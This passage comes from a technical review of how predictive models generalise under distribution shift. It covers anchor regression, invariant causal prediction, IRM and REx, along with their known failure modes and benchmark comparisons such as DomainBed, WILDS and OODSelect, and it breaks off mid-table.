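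Knowing the effect of X within the training data may still not be enough to predict outcomes in a new country. People there may have values of X that nobody in the old country had, and many functions that agree on the old values differ on the new ones. Christiansen and colleagues show that predicting outcomes at those new values requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function. Kostin and colleagues' example avoids the problem because every relationship in it is a straight line.

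### Shifts of limited size

*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (Jakobsen and Peters, 2020) describes the two predictors in the last example, ordinary regression and the causal predictor, as two ends of a spectrum. Ordinary regression is best if the new domain is the same as the old one, and the causal predictor is best if the features can change without limit. When the change is moderate, a predictor between the two may do better than either.

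In the hidden-confounder example, suppose the developer expects s to lie between −1 and 1. The predictor with the smallest worst-case error over that range is 4X/3. Its error is 14/9 + s²/9, which is at most 1.67 within the range. The worst-case error is 1.75 for 1.5X and 2 for the causal predictor. 4X/3 has a lower error than the causal predictor as long as s is between −2 and 2, a range twice as wide as the one the developer planned for.

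Beyond that point the compromise is worse, and Christiansen and colleagues prove a general version of this. A predictor designed for a certain class of interventions has a worst-case error no higher than the causal predictor's if the real interventions belong to that class, but it can do worse if they don't. Overestimating the possible changes is therefore safer than underestimating them, although it means giving up some accuracy.

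Anchor regression is a method for choosing a point on this spectrum from data, and Bühlmann (2018) describes it in the preprint of his article. When the training data come from several countries, it splits the squared error of a linear rule into two parts. One part, W, is the variation of the errors within countries. The other, B, comes from each country's average error, so it is large if the rule predicts too high in some countries and too low in others. The method then minimises

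W + γB

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalizes the rule more heavily for average errors within each country. Under the method's linear model, this sum equals the worst-case error over new countries that differ from the average in the same directions as the training countries, by up to √γ times as much. To protect against differences twice as large as those among the training countries, a developer would therefore set γ to 4.

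This result holds even if the country affects the outcome directly or through hidden variables, so it does not need the premises of the causal argument. It instead assumes that a new country differs in the same ways that the training countries differ from one another. It would not protect against errors from a symptom whose baseline was the same in every training country but different in the new one.

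### Selection diagrams and the stable blanket

Kostin and colleagues' example has a model that is stable and more accurate than the parents-only model, because it also uses the unchanged effect X₄. To find such features in general, one needs to know which mechanisms differ between the two countries. A selection diagram records this. It is a causal graph with an extra node, s, which has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs. For the worked example, the arrows are

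s → X₁ → Y

s → X₂ → Y

s → X₃ ← Y

Y → X₄

A feature set is invariant if it blocks every path between s and Y. A path such as s → X₁ → Y is open unless the set includes the middle variable, X₁. The same is true when the middle variable causes both of its neighbours. When both neighbours cause the middle variable, as with X₃, the path is blocked unless the set includes that variable or something it causes. A high value of X₃ may come from a high outcome or from the new country's higher baseline, so a model that uses X₃ also needs the country as an input.

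The set {X₁, X₂} blocks all three paths, and so does {X₁, X₂, X₄}. Leaving out X₂ opens the second path, which is why the model with a missing cause was unstable. If the country changed the outcome's mechanism, there would be a direct arrow from s to Y that no set of features could block. This happens in the extension with c, where none of the three models was stable and the one with the most features did best. We can use the diagram to identify stable models, but not to predict which model's performance will drop least when none is stable.

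If there are no hidden confounders and the outcome's own mechanism is the same, a simple rule gives the largest invariant set:

1. Start with all the features.
2. Find the direct effects of Y whose own mechanisms differ between the countries.
3. Remove those effects and everything that they cause, directly or indirectly.

In the lung cancer example, where a country widens its screening programme, the rule removes weight loss and anything that results from it. It keeps smoking, age and any symptom that the programme does not affect. The second illness that also causes weight loss may stay too, but it is no longer useful, because it helped only as another explanation for the weight loss.

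*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name "stable blanket" for the smallest part of this set that predicts Y as well as the whole. Kostin and colleagues use the name for the whole set. The stable blanket consists of the causal parents, the direct effects that remain after applying the rule, and the other causes of those effects. Pfister and colleagues prove that it gives the lowest average squared error of any feature set for which the expected outcome, given the features, is the same in every domain. The blanket includes every feature that adds information if no mechanism changes, and only the parents if all the features' mechanisms change. A parents-only model is therefore the right choice among stable models when every symptom is unreliable, but it leaves out useful features when some symptoms are reliable.

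Hidden confounders make the choice harder because there may be several invariant sets that can't be enlarged without losing stability, with no rule for deciding which is best. According to Kostin and colleagues, d features can produce as many as 2^(d/4) such sets, or up to 1,024 for a dataset with 40 features.

### More stable information can make the worst case worse

The rule removes some features whose own mechanisms are the same in both countries, because they lie downstream of a feature whose mechanism changed. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, examine a method designed to keep them. It calculates how such a feature would relate to the outcome if someone had set the value of the changed feature directly. Liu, Zheng and colleagues prove that using every stable mechanism in this way does not always give the best worst-case result.

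To illustrate their result, suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a blood test detects 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy. A drug makes the test uninformative. The disease and the drug affect the test in the same way in every hospital, but hospitals differ in which patients they give the drug to. The method uses the test result when the patient is not on the drug, and otherwise predicts a risk of 10%.

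If a hospital gives the drug to every sick patient and to nobody else, the model predicts a 10% risk for all the sick patients, because the test provides no information about them. The model uses the test only for healthy patients, and it raises the predicted risk for a fifth of them. The average squared error is 0.099, compared with 0.090 for a model that ignores the test and predicts 10% for everyone. The test's mechanism was stable, but under this hospital's policy, using the test made the predictions worse on average.

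Liu, Zheng and colleagues also show that using all the stable mechanisms is the best choice if the outcome has no direct effect on anything downstream of its changed effects. The invented case does not meet this condition, because the disease directly affects the test, which is downstream of the drug.

### What ordinary training does with varied countries

All of these rules require someone to draw the diagram. Ordinary training does not, and in linear models it moves towards the stable answer if the training countries are varied enough. Pfister and colleagues show this with one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂, whose baseline differs between countries:

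Y = X₁ + U

X₂ = Y + I + U₂

Here I is the country's baseline, and v is its variance across the training countries. The noise terms have variance 1. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + v). If the training countries are identical, v is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If v is 8, the weight is 0.1, because X₂ now predicts the outcome poorly in the pooled data. Pfister and colleagues prove that in linear models, under certain conditions, the weight on every feature outside the stable blanket shrinks towards zero as the differences between training countries grow.

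By the same formulas, the pooled model is more accurate than the causal model as long as the new country's baseline is within √(2(1 + v)) of the training average. That limit is 1.41 if the training countries are identical (v = 0) and 4.24 if v is 8. When v is 8, the causal model is more accurate only if the new country is more than about 1.5 standard deviations from the training average.

Requiring stability explicitly should therefore help most when the training countries are alike and the new one is very different. But as Bühlmann notes, identifying causes from data depends on variation between the training domains, so similar training countries also provide the least evidence about which features are stable.

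## Methods that search several datasets for stable relationships

Developers rarely know the causal graph, so several methods try to find stable relationships from data alone. These methods compare the training domains and keep the relationships that are the same in all of them, assuming these will also hold in a new domain.

### Invariant causal prediction

If no domain changes the outcome's own mechanism and there is no hidden confounder, the outcome depends on its causal parents in the same way everywhere. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this fact in reverse, to find the parents. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

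1. For every possible set of features S, fit a regression of the outcome on those features in each domain.
2. Test whether the weights and the spread of the errors are the same in all domains, allowing for chance. Discard the set if they are not.
3. Return only the features that belong to every set that passed.

The answer is therefore an intersection:

Ŝ = ⋂ { S : S passes the test }

Several sets of features may pass the stability test, and the data cannot show which of them is the set of true causes. But if the true set passes, any feature shared by all the passing sets must be a true cause. If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, the true set has at least a 95% chance of passing, so there is at least a 95% chance that every shared feature is a true cause.

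The features the method returns may still leave out most of the causes. With a single training domain, there are no other domains to compare it with, so even the set with no features passes the stability test and the method returns nothing. With unlimited data, each extra domain can add features to the result but never remove one. The number of sets to test is also a problem, because 40 features have more than a trillion subsets.

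### Invariant risk minimisation

Choosing among features makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel causes a label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore proposed to learn new features from the raw data. A network Φ turns each image into a few numbers (a representation), and a classifier w makes a prediction from them. If Rₑ is the average error in domain e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

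minimise over Φ and w: Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training domain

Their simplest example has one cause and one effect, where N and N₂ are random noise:

Y = X₁ + N

X₂ = Y + N₂

The variance of N is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, while the variance of N₂ is always 1. A regression on both features gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, so no single regression on both features is best in both domains. A regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both domains, and IRM accepts this regression. Invariant causal prediction would reject it because the variance of the errors differs between the domains.

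The constraint is hard to compute, since checking a single Φ means finding the best classifier in every domain. The practical version replaces it with a penalty. Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies every prediction:

minimise over Φ: Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in domain e. If it would, w = 1 is not the best choice there and the penalty is positive. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary training, and a larger λ puts more weight on stability.

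### Anchor regression and risk extrapolation

Anchor regression is the compromise from the previous section, which penalises a linear rule by a factor γ for its average error in each country. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, show that it needs little more than an ordinary regression. When the anchor (the variable that separates the domains) is the country, the steps are:

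1. Subtract the overall average from every variable.
2. Split each value into its country's average and the remainder, and multiply the country's average by √γ.
3. Run an ordinary regression on the result.

With γ above 1, this exaggerates the differences between countries, so a rule that does not fit those differences becomes expensive. In one of their examples, two training countries shift a feature X by −1 and +1, and a hidden variable H affects both X and the outcome:

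X = shift + H + V

Y = X + 2H + U

H, V and U have variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, but the regression weight is 1 + 2/(2 + γ), which approaches 1 only as γ grows. The table gives the average squared error in a new country that shifts X by s.

| Method | Weight on X | s = 0 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.00 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.35 | 6.06 |
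| Causal effect (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal effect predicts better than the γ = 5 rule only when s is above about 3.5 in either direction. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also consider a new country that shifts the hidden variable instead of X. There the causal effect predicts worse than ordinary regression for every shift size, much as the parents-only model did when the outcome's own baseline changed. The developer must choose γ without data from the new country, so the choice is a guess about how different that country will be.

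Risk extrapolation, or REx, compares only the size of the errors. In its simpler form, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduces, it adds a penalty on the variance of the training domains' average errors:

minimise: Σ Rₑ + β · Var(Rₑ)

A rule that relies on an unstable feature will usually be more accurate in some domains than in others, and the penalty discourages such differences. But some domains are harder to predict for any model. Anaemia was harder to predict in Liberia than in Armenia even with local training data, and REx could narrow that gap by making the Armenian predictions worse. IRM has an advantage here because it allows the amount of noise to vary between domains.

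### Coloured digits

IRM became known through an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a test with a built-in spurious correlation:

1. Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip a random 25% of the labels.
3. Colour each image red or green. The colour agrees with the final label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

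A rule that uses only the digit's shape can be right 75% of the time in every domain. A rule that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on average across the two training domains, but 10% of the time in the test domain.

| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
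| Ideal model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary training produced a model that relied mostly on colour. IRM's accuracy came within about 6 percentage points of the greyscale network's, even though IRM received no information about which feature to ignore. It used only the difference in how often colour matched the label in the two training datasets, which was 80% in one and 90% in the other.

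The Colored MNIST experiment shows that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can discard a spurious feature under favourable conditions. A designed test is useful here because the right answer is known, but Arjovsky and colleagues chose the conditions. Shape predicts the label equally well in all three domains, so a perfectly stable rule exists. Colour is the only unstable feature, and its relationship to the label varies between the training domains and reverses in the test domain. The 25% label noise makes colour a better predictor than shape in training. The experiment cannot show how often hospitals or countries differ in this way.

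The choice of settings also favoured IRM. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept those with the highest accuracy in the domain where the model did worst, with the test domain included, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a later method, reports 50 trials and a chosen penalty weight λ of about 91,257. A developer preparing a model for an unseen country could not choose settings this way, because they would have no test data from that country.

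Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with a squared-error loss and 100 random settings for each method. IRM usually had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But when they picked the IRM network that scored best on the training objective, its test loss was notably worse than if it had always predicted zero, the midpoint between the two labels. They therefore could not tell from the training data which settings would make IRM do better on the test data.

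*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) varied the test by using two colours for each label and dividing the training data into domains in two different ways. IRM, run with its developers' code, never beat ordinary training, although a network using greyscale images worked perfectly. If the two labels had no colours in common, as the description suggests, colour identified the label in every training domain, and nothing in the data showed that this relationship was unstable.

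### Too few training domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training domains IRM needs. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the outcome in every domain, while the relationship for other, unstable features varies. With linear relationships and unlimited data, IRM finds the best stable rule if there are more training domains than unstable features. If there are not, its solution generally relies on some unstable features.

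Suppose two symptoms each have an average score of 0 in healthy people, and their scores vary randomly by the same amount everywhere. In sick people, the averages are 3 and 1 in country A, and 1 and 3 in country B. Each symptom alone is unstable, but their sum averages 4 in the sick and 0 in the healthy in both countries. If the disease is equally common in both, the sum counts as a stable feature. It also makes predictions more accurate, so IRM will favor a rule that includes it.

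Suppose that both symptoms average 1 among the sick in country C, so their sum averages only 2 there. If half of all people are sick, the best cut-off in A and B is 2, and a rule based on the sum would miss half of the sick in C. If C had been a third training country, this problem would have disappeared, because no weighted sum of the symptoms has the same average among the sick in all three countries unless both weights are zero.

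The coloured digits have one unstable feature, so their two training domains are enough by this count. Medical records may have dozens of unstable features, and few studies include data from dozens of countries. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues also requires the number of domains to grow with the size of the model. They call this requirement pessimistic, since two domains were often enough in their experiments.

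For non-linear models, having more domains than unstable features may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that ignores the unstable features in almost all training cases but uses them, as ordinary training would, in unusual cases. These cases become exponentially rarer as the number of unstable features grows, so they barely affect the IRM penalty. In a sufficiently different country, almost every case is unusual, so the rule behaves like an ordinarily trained model. If the unstable correlations reverse there, it is wrong almost every time. The theorem shows that such a rule can score very well on the IRM objective, but not that a network will learn it. Similar results hold for REx and other alternatives.

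### A penalty that misses instability

Even with many domains, the practical version of IRM can accept an unstable rule. Kamath and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the coloured digits. The label is +1 or −1. Shape indicates the wrong label in 10% of images in every domain, while colour indicates the wrong label in a share p that varies by domain. The training domains have p = 0.2 and p = 0.25, so shape now predicts the label better than colour does.

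Let a be the prediction when shape and colour both point to +1, and b the prediction when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. The other two cases are the same with the signs reversed. For squared error, the penalty is zero in a domain when

a²(0.9 − 0.8p) + b²(0.1 + 0.8p) = a(0.9 − p) + b(p − 0.1)

One solution is a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour. Another is a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which relies heavily on colour. Both sides of the equation are straight lines in p, and for the second solution they coincide, so the penalty is zero for every p and would stay zero however many training domains were added. IRM picks this solution over the stable rule because its training loss (half the average squared error, shown in the table) is lower.

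| Rule | a | b | Loss at p = 0.2 | Loss at p = 0.25 | Loss at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly stable rule | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalty misses the instability because it tests only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would improve them. For a rule to be truly stable, each prediction must correspond to the same average label in every dataset. When shape and colour both point to +1, the IRM rule predicts 0.96. The average label in those cases is 0.95 at p = 0.2 but 0 at p = 0.9.

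The damage affects the model's confidence but not its accuracy, because all three rules follow the shape and so give the same yes-or-no answers. With real networks and coloured images, IRM had about the same test loss as ordinary training, and it became clearly worse only when the network processed shape and colour separately.

In a finite sample, even a stable relationship looks slightly different in each domain. When Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions in three training domains by at most half a percentage point, the only rule that still met the strict condition was to predict zero for everyone. A moderate λ allows for these small differences, which is one reason the choice of λ matters.

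### When the training countries differ in only one cause

These methods can also fail when the outcome has a simple, stable mechanism. In the previous section's linear example, the outcome is the sum of two causes, X₁ and X₂, plus noise. Its two effects, X₃ and X₄, are noisy copies of it.

Suppose the two training countries differ only in the baseline of X₁, and there is enough data for every test to give the right answer. Invariant causal prediction checks all 16 sets of features. The eight that include X₁ pass, because the country gives no further information about the outcome once X₁ is known. The eight that leave it out fail, because the difference in X₁ makes the average outcome differ between the countries. Only X₁ belongs to every set that passed, so the method correctly identifies X₁ as a cause but misses X₂, which is also a cause.

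IRM keeps all four features instead. Ordinary training gives (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3, which is the best rule in both countries, so the IRM penalty is zero and λ has no effect. The rule's average squared error is 1/3 in both countries, so the REx penalty is zero too. The rule's errors average to zero in each country, so anchor regression gives the same rule for every γ.

In the new country, X₁, X₂ and X₃ are all higher by t. At t = 2, the model with X₁ alone has an error of 6, and the model that the other methods all select has an error of 0.78. The best stable model, which uses X₁, X₂ and X₄, has an error of 0.50, but none of the methods finds it. X₃ behaved identically in both training countries, so the training data contained no evidence that it would change.

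More varied training countries would help. If there were several, and the baselines of X₂ and X₃ also varied between them, only {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄} would pass. Invariant causal prediction would then return both causes, X₁ and X₂, and predicting from them would give an error of 1. IRM in its ideal form searches for the most accurate stable rule, so it could keep X₄ and reach an error of 0.50.

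More generally, IRM should not improve on ordinary training when P(Y|X) is the same in every training domain, a point *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also makes. REx may still help under covariate shift if the model is too simple to fit every domain well, but a linear model fits this example exactly.

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label pictures by looking at them, the relationship between picture and label is often stable, which would explain why ordinary training works so well on many image tasks. Cai and colleagues' results on the satellite land-use task fit this explanation, since they traced almost none of the loss in performance to concept shift. When the relationship is stable, IRM has little to correct, even if the new domain contains many unfamiliar images.

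### Repairs

Researchers soon proposed changes to the objectives. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) treats the domains as players in a game, each adjusting its own classifier until none can gain by changing it. It reports accuracy that is similar to or better than IRM's and varies much less. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, made a small change to the REx penalty, replacing the variance with its square root, and gave theory to support the change and guide the choice of the penalty's weight. Both methods are still limited to the information in the training domains.

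*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) addresses incomplete sets of causes, which can look stable in training, as X₁ does above. The method learns one representation that is meant to be stable and another for everything else, and it penalizes the model if the two are related among cases with the same outcome. This would stop a model from putting X₁ in one representation and X₂ in the other, because among people with the same Y, X₁ and X₂ add up to nearly the same total, so those with a high X₁ tend to have a low X₂. Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that the method recovers all the causes and nothing else, provided that the stability condition excludes every effect. The condition cannot exclude X₃ if X₃ never changed in training.

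By 2026 these methods had not replaced ordinary training. Kostin and colleagues write that ordinary training frequently beats them on realistic benchmarks. One reason they give is that the training domains usually don't contain enough information to identify the stable features. Another is that a model restricted to those features may predict poorly in the country where it will be used. Newer methods relax the original aim. Some allow for data that identify the stable features only in part, and others protect only against shifts of limited size, as anchor regression does.

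*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) still recommends IRM as the statistical remedy for distribution shift and suggests using it on chest X-rays from several hospitals. The supporting result assumes that the training domains are sufficiently diverse, a condition the examples above don't meet. Fokoué also treats any invariant feature as causal, but in the linear example, X₄ is an effect of the outcome and is still invariant as long as its own mechanism stays the same.

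## Benchmark comparisons of causal methods with ordinary training

Most of the evidence that ordinary training performs about as well as IRM and similar methods comes from benchmarks, which run many methods on the same datasets with the same amount of tuning. The results are fairly consistent, but researchers disagree about whether the datasets contain the kind of change that causal methods address.

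### DomainBed, WILDS and TableShift

By 2020, researchers had proposed more than thirty methods for domain generalisation, but each team used its own networks, datasets and way of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test for image classifiers, to compare such methods fairly. They ran ordinary training, IRM and seven other methods on seven datasets, each time training on all domains but one and testing on the one left out. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and in Terra Incognita they are four places where camera traps photograph wild animals. The researchers tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

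With settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains and IRM averaged 66.0%. The best method, which makes the features of different domains statistically similar, averaged 67.2%. Most of IRM's deficit came from one large dataset, DomainNet, where it was 5.5 points behind ordinary training. On each of the other six datasets, the two were within 1.3 points.

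Ordinary training also beat the best earlier results on several datasets, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images. These results suggest that part of the older methods' apparent advantage came from comparing them with weak versions of ordinary training. Some of those methods might improve with the same changes, so they could still be useful. In the published version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz extended the comparison to fourteen methods, including REx, and reached the same conclusion.

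WILDS, the source of the satellite tasks described earlier, uses shifts that occur in practice. According to *Wilds* (2020), its developers consulted experts in each field and gave every task several training domains, hoping that methods could use the differences between them to learn robust models. For most tasks, they chose the methods' settings using domains that were in neither the training nor the test set. This should suit IRM better than choosing settings by accuracy on the training domains, but neither IRM nor the other specialized methods consistently beat ordinary training.

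Gardner and colleagues extended the comparison to tabular data in 2023 with TableShift, which has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They chose settings by accuracy in the training domains. Some of the robust methods had smaller shift gaps than ordinary training, but they were also less accurate in the training domains. A smaller gap does not by itself make a model better. A model that falls from 74% to 72% in a new domain has a smaller gap than one that falls from 80% to 75%, but is still less accurate there.

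### Why the rule for choosing a model matters

IRM has a penalty weight λ, and with λ = 0 it is the same as ordinary training. The result of a comparison therefore depends on who chooses λ and with what data. DomainBed compares three rules:

1. Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
2. Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the domains left out. Then retrain on all of them.
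3. Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, because a developer would have no such images.

The table separates the coloured digits, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed to contain a spurious correlation, from the average of the other six datasets.

| Rule for choosing settings | Coloured digits, ordinary training | Coloured digits, IRM | Other six, ordinary training | Other six, IRM |
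|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Leaving out one training domain | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

These scores for the coloured digits are averages over three tests, each leaving a different domain out of training, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% in the original experiment.

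The first rule removes IRM's advantage on the digits when the reversed domain is hidden. In that case, colour predicts the labels of the held-out images from the other domains better than shape does, so the rule selects a network that relies on colour even if IRM has produced a better one. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives this as a major reason why many methods score lower in DomainBed than in their own papers.

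The second rule has a different problem on this dataset, which has only three domains. Hiding one for testing and leaving out another to choose settings leaves only one for training. IRM then has no domains to compare, so the rule selects settings that work without any comparison.

With the oracle, IRM beats ordinary training by almost 12 points on the digits but trails it by an average of 1.8 points on the other six datasets. Its small lead in the overall average (69.2% to 68.9%) comes entirely from the digits. The choice of rule also affects ordinary training. On Terra Incognita, the oracle raises the accuracy of ordinary training from 47.2% to 52.7%, a larger gain than any special method achieves over it there under the first rule.

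Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Any such rule relies on an assumption about the new country, as the method does. Choosing settings by their accuracy in the training countries assumes that the new country resembles them, which undermines a method intended for countries that don't.

Better selection would not solve every problem. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) finds that many methods learn features that look the same across the training domains but differ in an unseen domain.

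### Newer comparisons and larger pretrained models

Networks in tests like DomainBed are usually pretrained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that this can leak information about the test domain, and that choosing settings using data from that domain (oracle selection) leaks further information. It recommends pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and using several test domains. It also provides new rankings under this protocol.

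Pretraining on web images has since raised scores far more than any special method did. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on features from CLIP, the image-and-text model, reaches 95.0% or 96.7% on PACS, depending on the version of CLIP, compared with 85.7% in DomainBed. The paper's own method, which also gives the classifier information about the domain, raises the 96.7% to only 96.8%. CLIP was trained on a wide range of web images, which probably included many sketches and cartoons, so PACS is no longer a good test of performance on unfamiliar domains.

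Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) compares ways of adapting these models on five DomainBed datasets. Retraining the whole model works better than adding small trainable parts, especially on Terra Incognita, but accuracy under large shifts is still about 60%. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) notes that combining several models often brings substantial gains where special training objectives do not.

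*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (October 2026) tested a method that rescales image features separately for each training domain. In a set of 384 training runs, the full method was less accurate than ordinary training on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The difference was not statistically significant, but an exact two-sided test on four datasets cannot give a p-value below 0.125. The method is not causal, so the study is only indirect evidence about IRM.

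One exception is *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), which introduces a method for medical scans that uses a large pretrained model's features unchanged. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on every dataset. However, its developers ran the comparison themselves, and as the title suggests, the method does not rely on invariance alone.

Broad pretraining does not remove spurious correlations either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 124 picture questions in which a misleading feature, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, causes models to answer wrongly. All 15 vision-language models tested, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worse than random guessing. The researchers started from questions that GPT-4o got wrong, so its low score is a result of that selection, and other models may find the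 same questions hard for other reasons. On new pictures generated with the misleading features, the models were right 23% to 51% of the time, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues then trained a small model on generated pictures for some of the misleading features and tested it on other features. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 35% to 78%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. Like the causal predictor in the theoretical examples, the retrained model stopped using shortcuts that usually work.

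### Accuracy on the line

The benchmarks don't explain why ordinary training does so well if it learns spurious correlations. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) seemed to explain this in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in the training domain against its accuracy in a new domain. On many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, so models that were more accurate in the training domain were also more accurate in the new one.

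A line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on new data accounted for 98% of the variation between models on the satellite land-use task in WILDS, and more than 99% on new versions of two standard photograph collections. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the network's size moved a model along the line but not off it. Models are usually less accurate on new data, but by a predictable amount.

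The plots use a stretched scale, on which a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. If Φ⁻¹ is the function that does the stretching, Miller and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with two classes,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy abroad) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home)

Here α is the share of the difference between the classes that remains in the new domain, and γ is the factor by which the noise grows. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, models with 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy in the original domain have 72%, 82% and 88% accuracy in the new one.

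Many readers took the line as evidence that spurious correlations are rare in practice. If models became more accurate on the original data by learning shortcuts that fail elsewhere, the more accurate models should do worse on data from other settings. On this reading, the practical advice would be to improve accuracy on the original data and not worry about causes. Miller and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote that it was unclear whether this was the only or best way to improve accuracy in other settings.

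The theorem also assumes that, apart from the changes in α and γ, any shift in the classes is in a random direction unrelated to what the models have learned. Shortcuts may violate this assumption. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, the line can disappear. A reversed shortcut is more like the adversary's choice than a random one, because training has already taught the models to use the feature that changes.

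In some of the study's datasets, models' accuracy in the training setting was not linearly related to their accuracy in a new setting. One example is Camelyon17, a WILDS task in which models look for tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and scan the tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital.

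### Groups for which better models do worse

Models that are more accurate on the original data can also be more accurate on new data overall, even if they rely on shortcuts that fail for some of the new cases. In an invented example, model A is right for 80% of patients at the original hospital, and model B is right for 90% because it has also learned a shortcut. At a new hospital, the shortcut still works for 700 of 1,000 patients, and among these A is right for 75% and B for 95%. For the other 300, A is right for 70% and B for 50%. B is still more accurate overall at the new hospital, with 81.5% against A's 73.5%, although it is 20 percentage points less accurate for those 300 patients.

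Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in well-known benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains and measure their accuracy there.
2. Record which cases in the new domain each model gets right.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give each case j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. Find the weights that minimise

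corr(accuracy at home, accuracy on the subset) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

4. Recalculate the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

The first term selects for cases that better models get wrong and worse models get right. The second keeps the subset at the chosen size.

In the chest X-ray comparison, models were trained on four collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested on a fifth collection from another institution. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86 when all 71,433 new X-rays were included, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000.

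The next table shows, for each dataset, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The figures come from the paper's detailed results, where the X-ray correlation is −0.46 for the same subset size. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| New domain | Cases | Correlation, all cases | Largest negative subset | Share of cases | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
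|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
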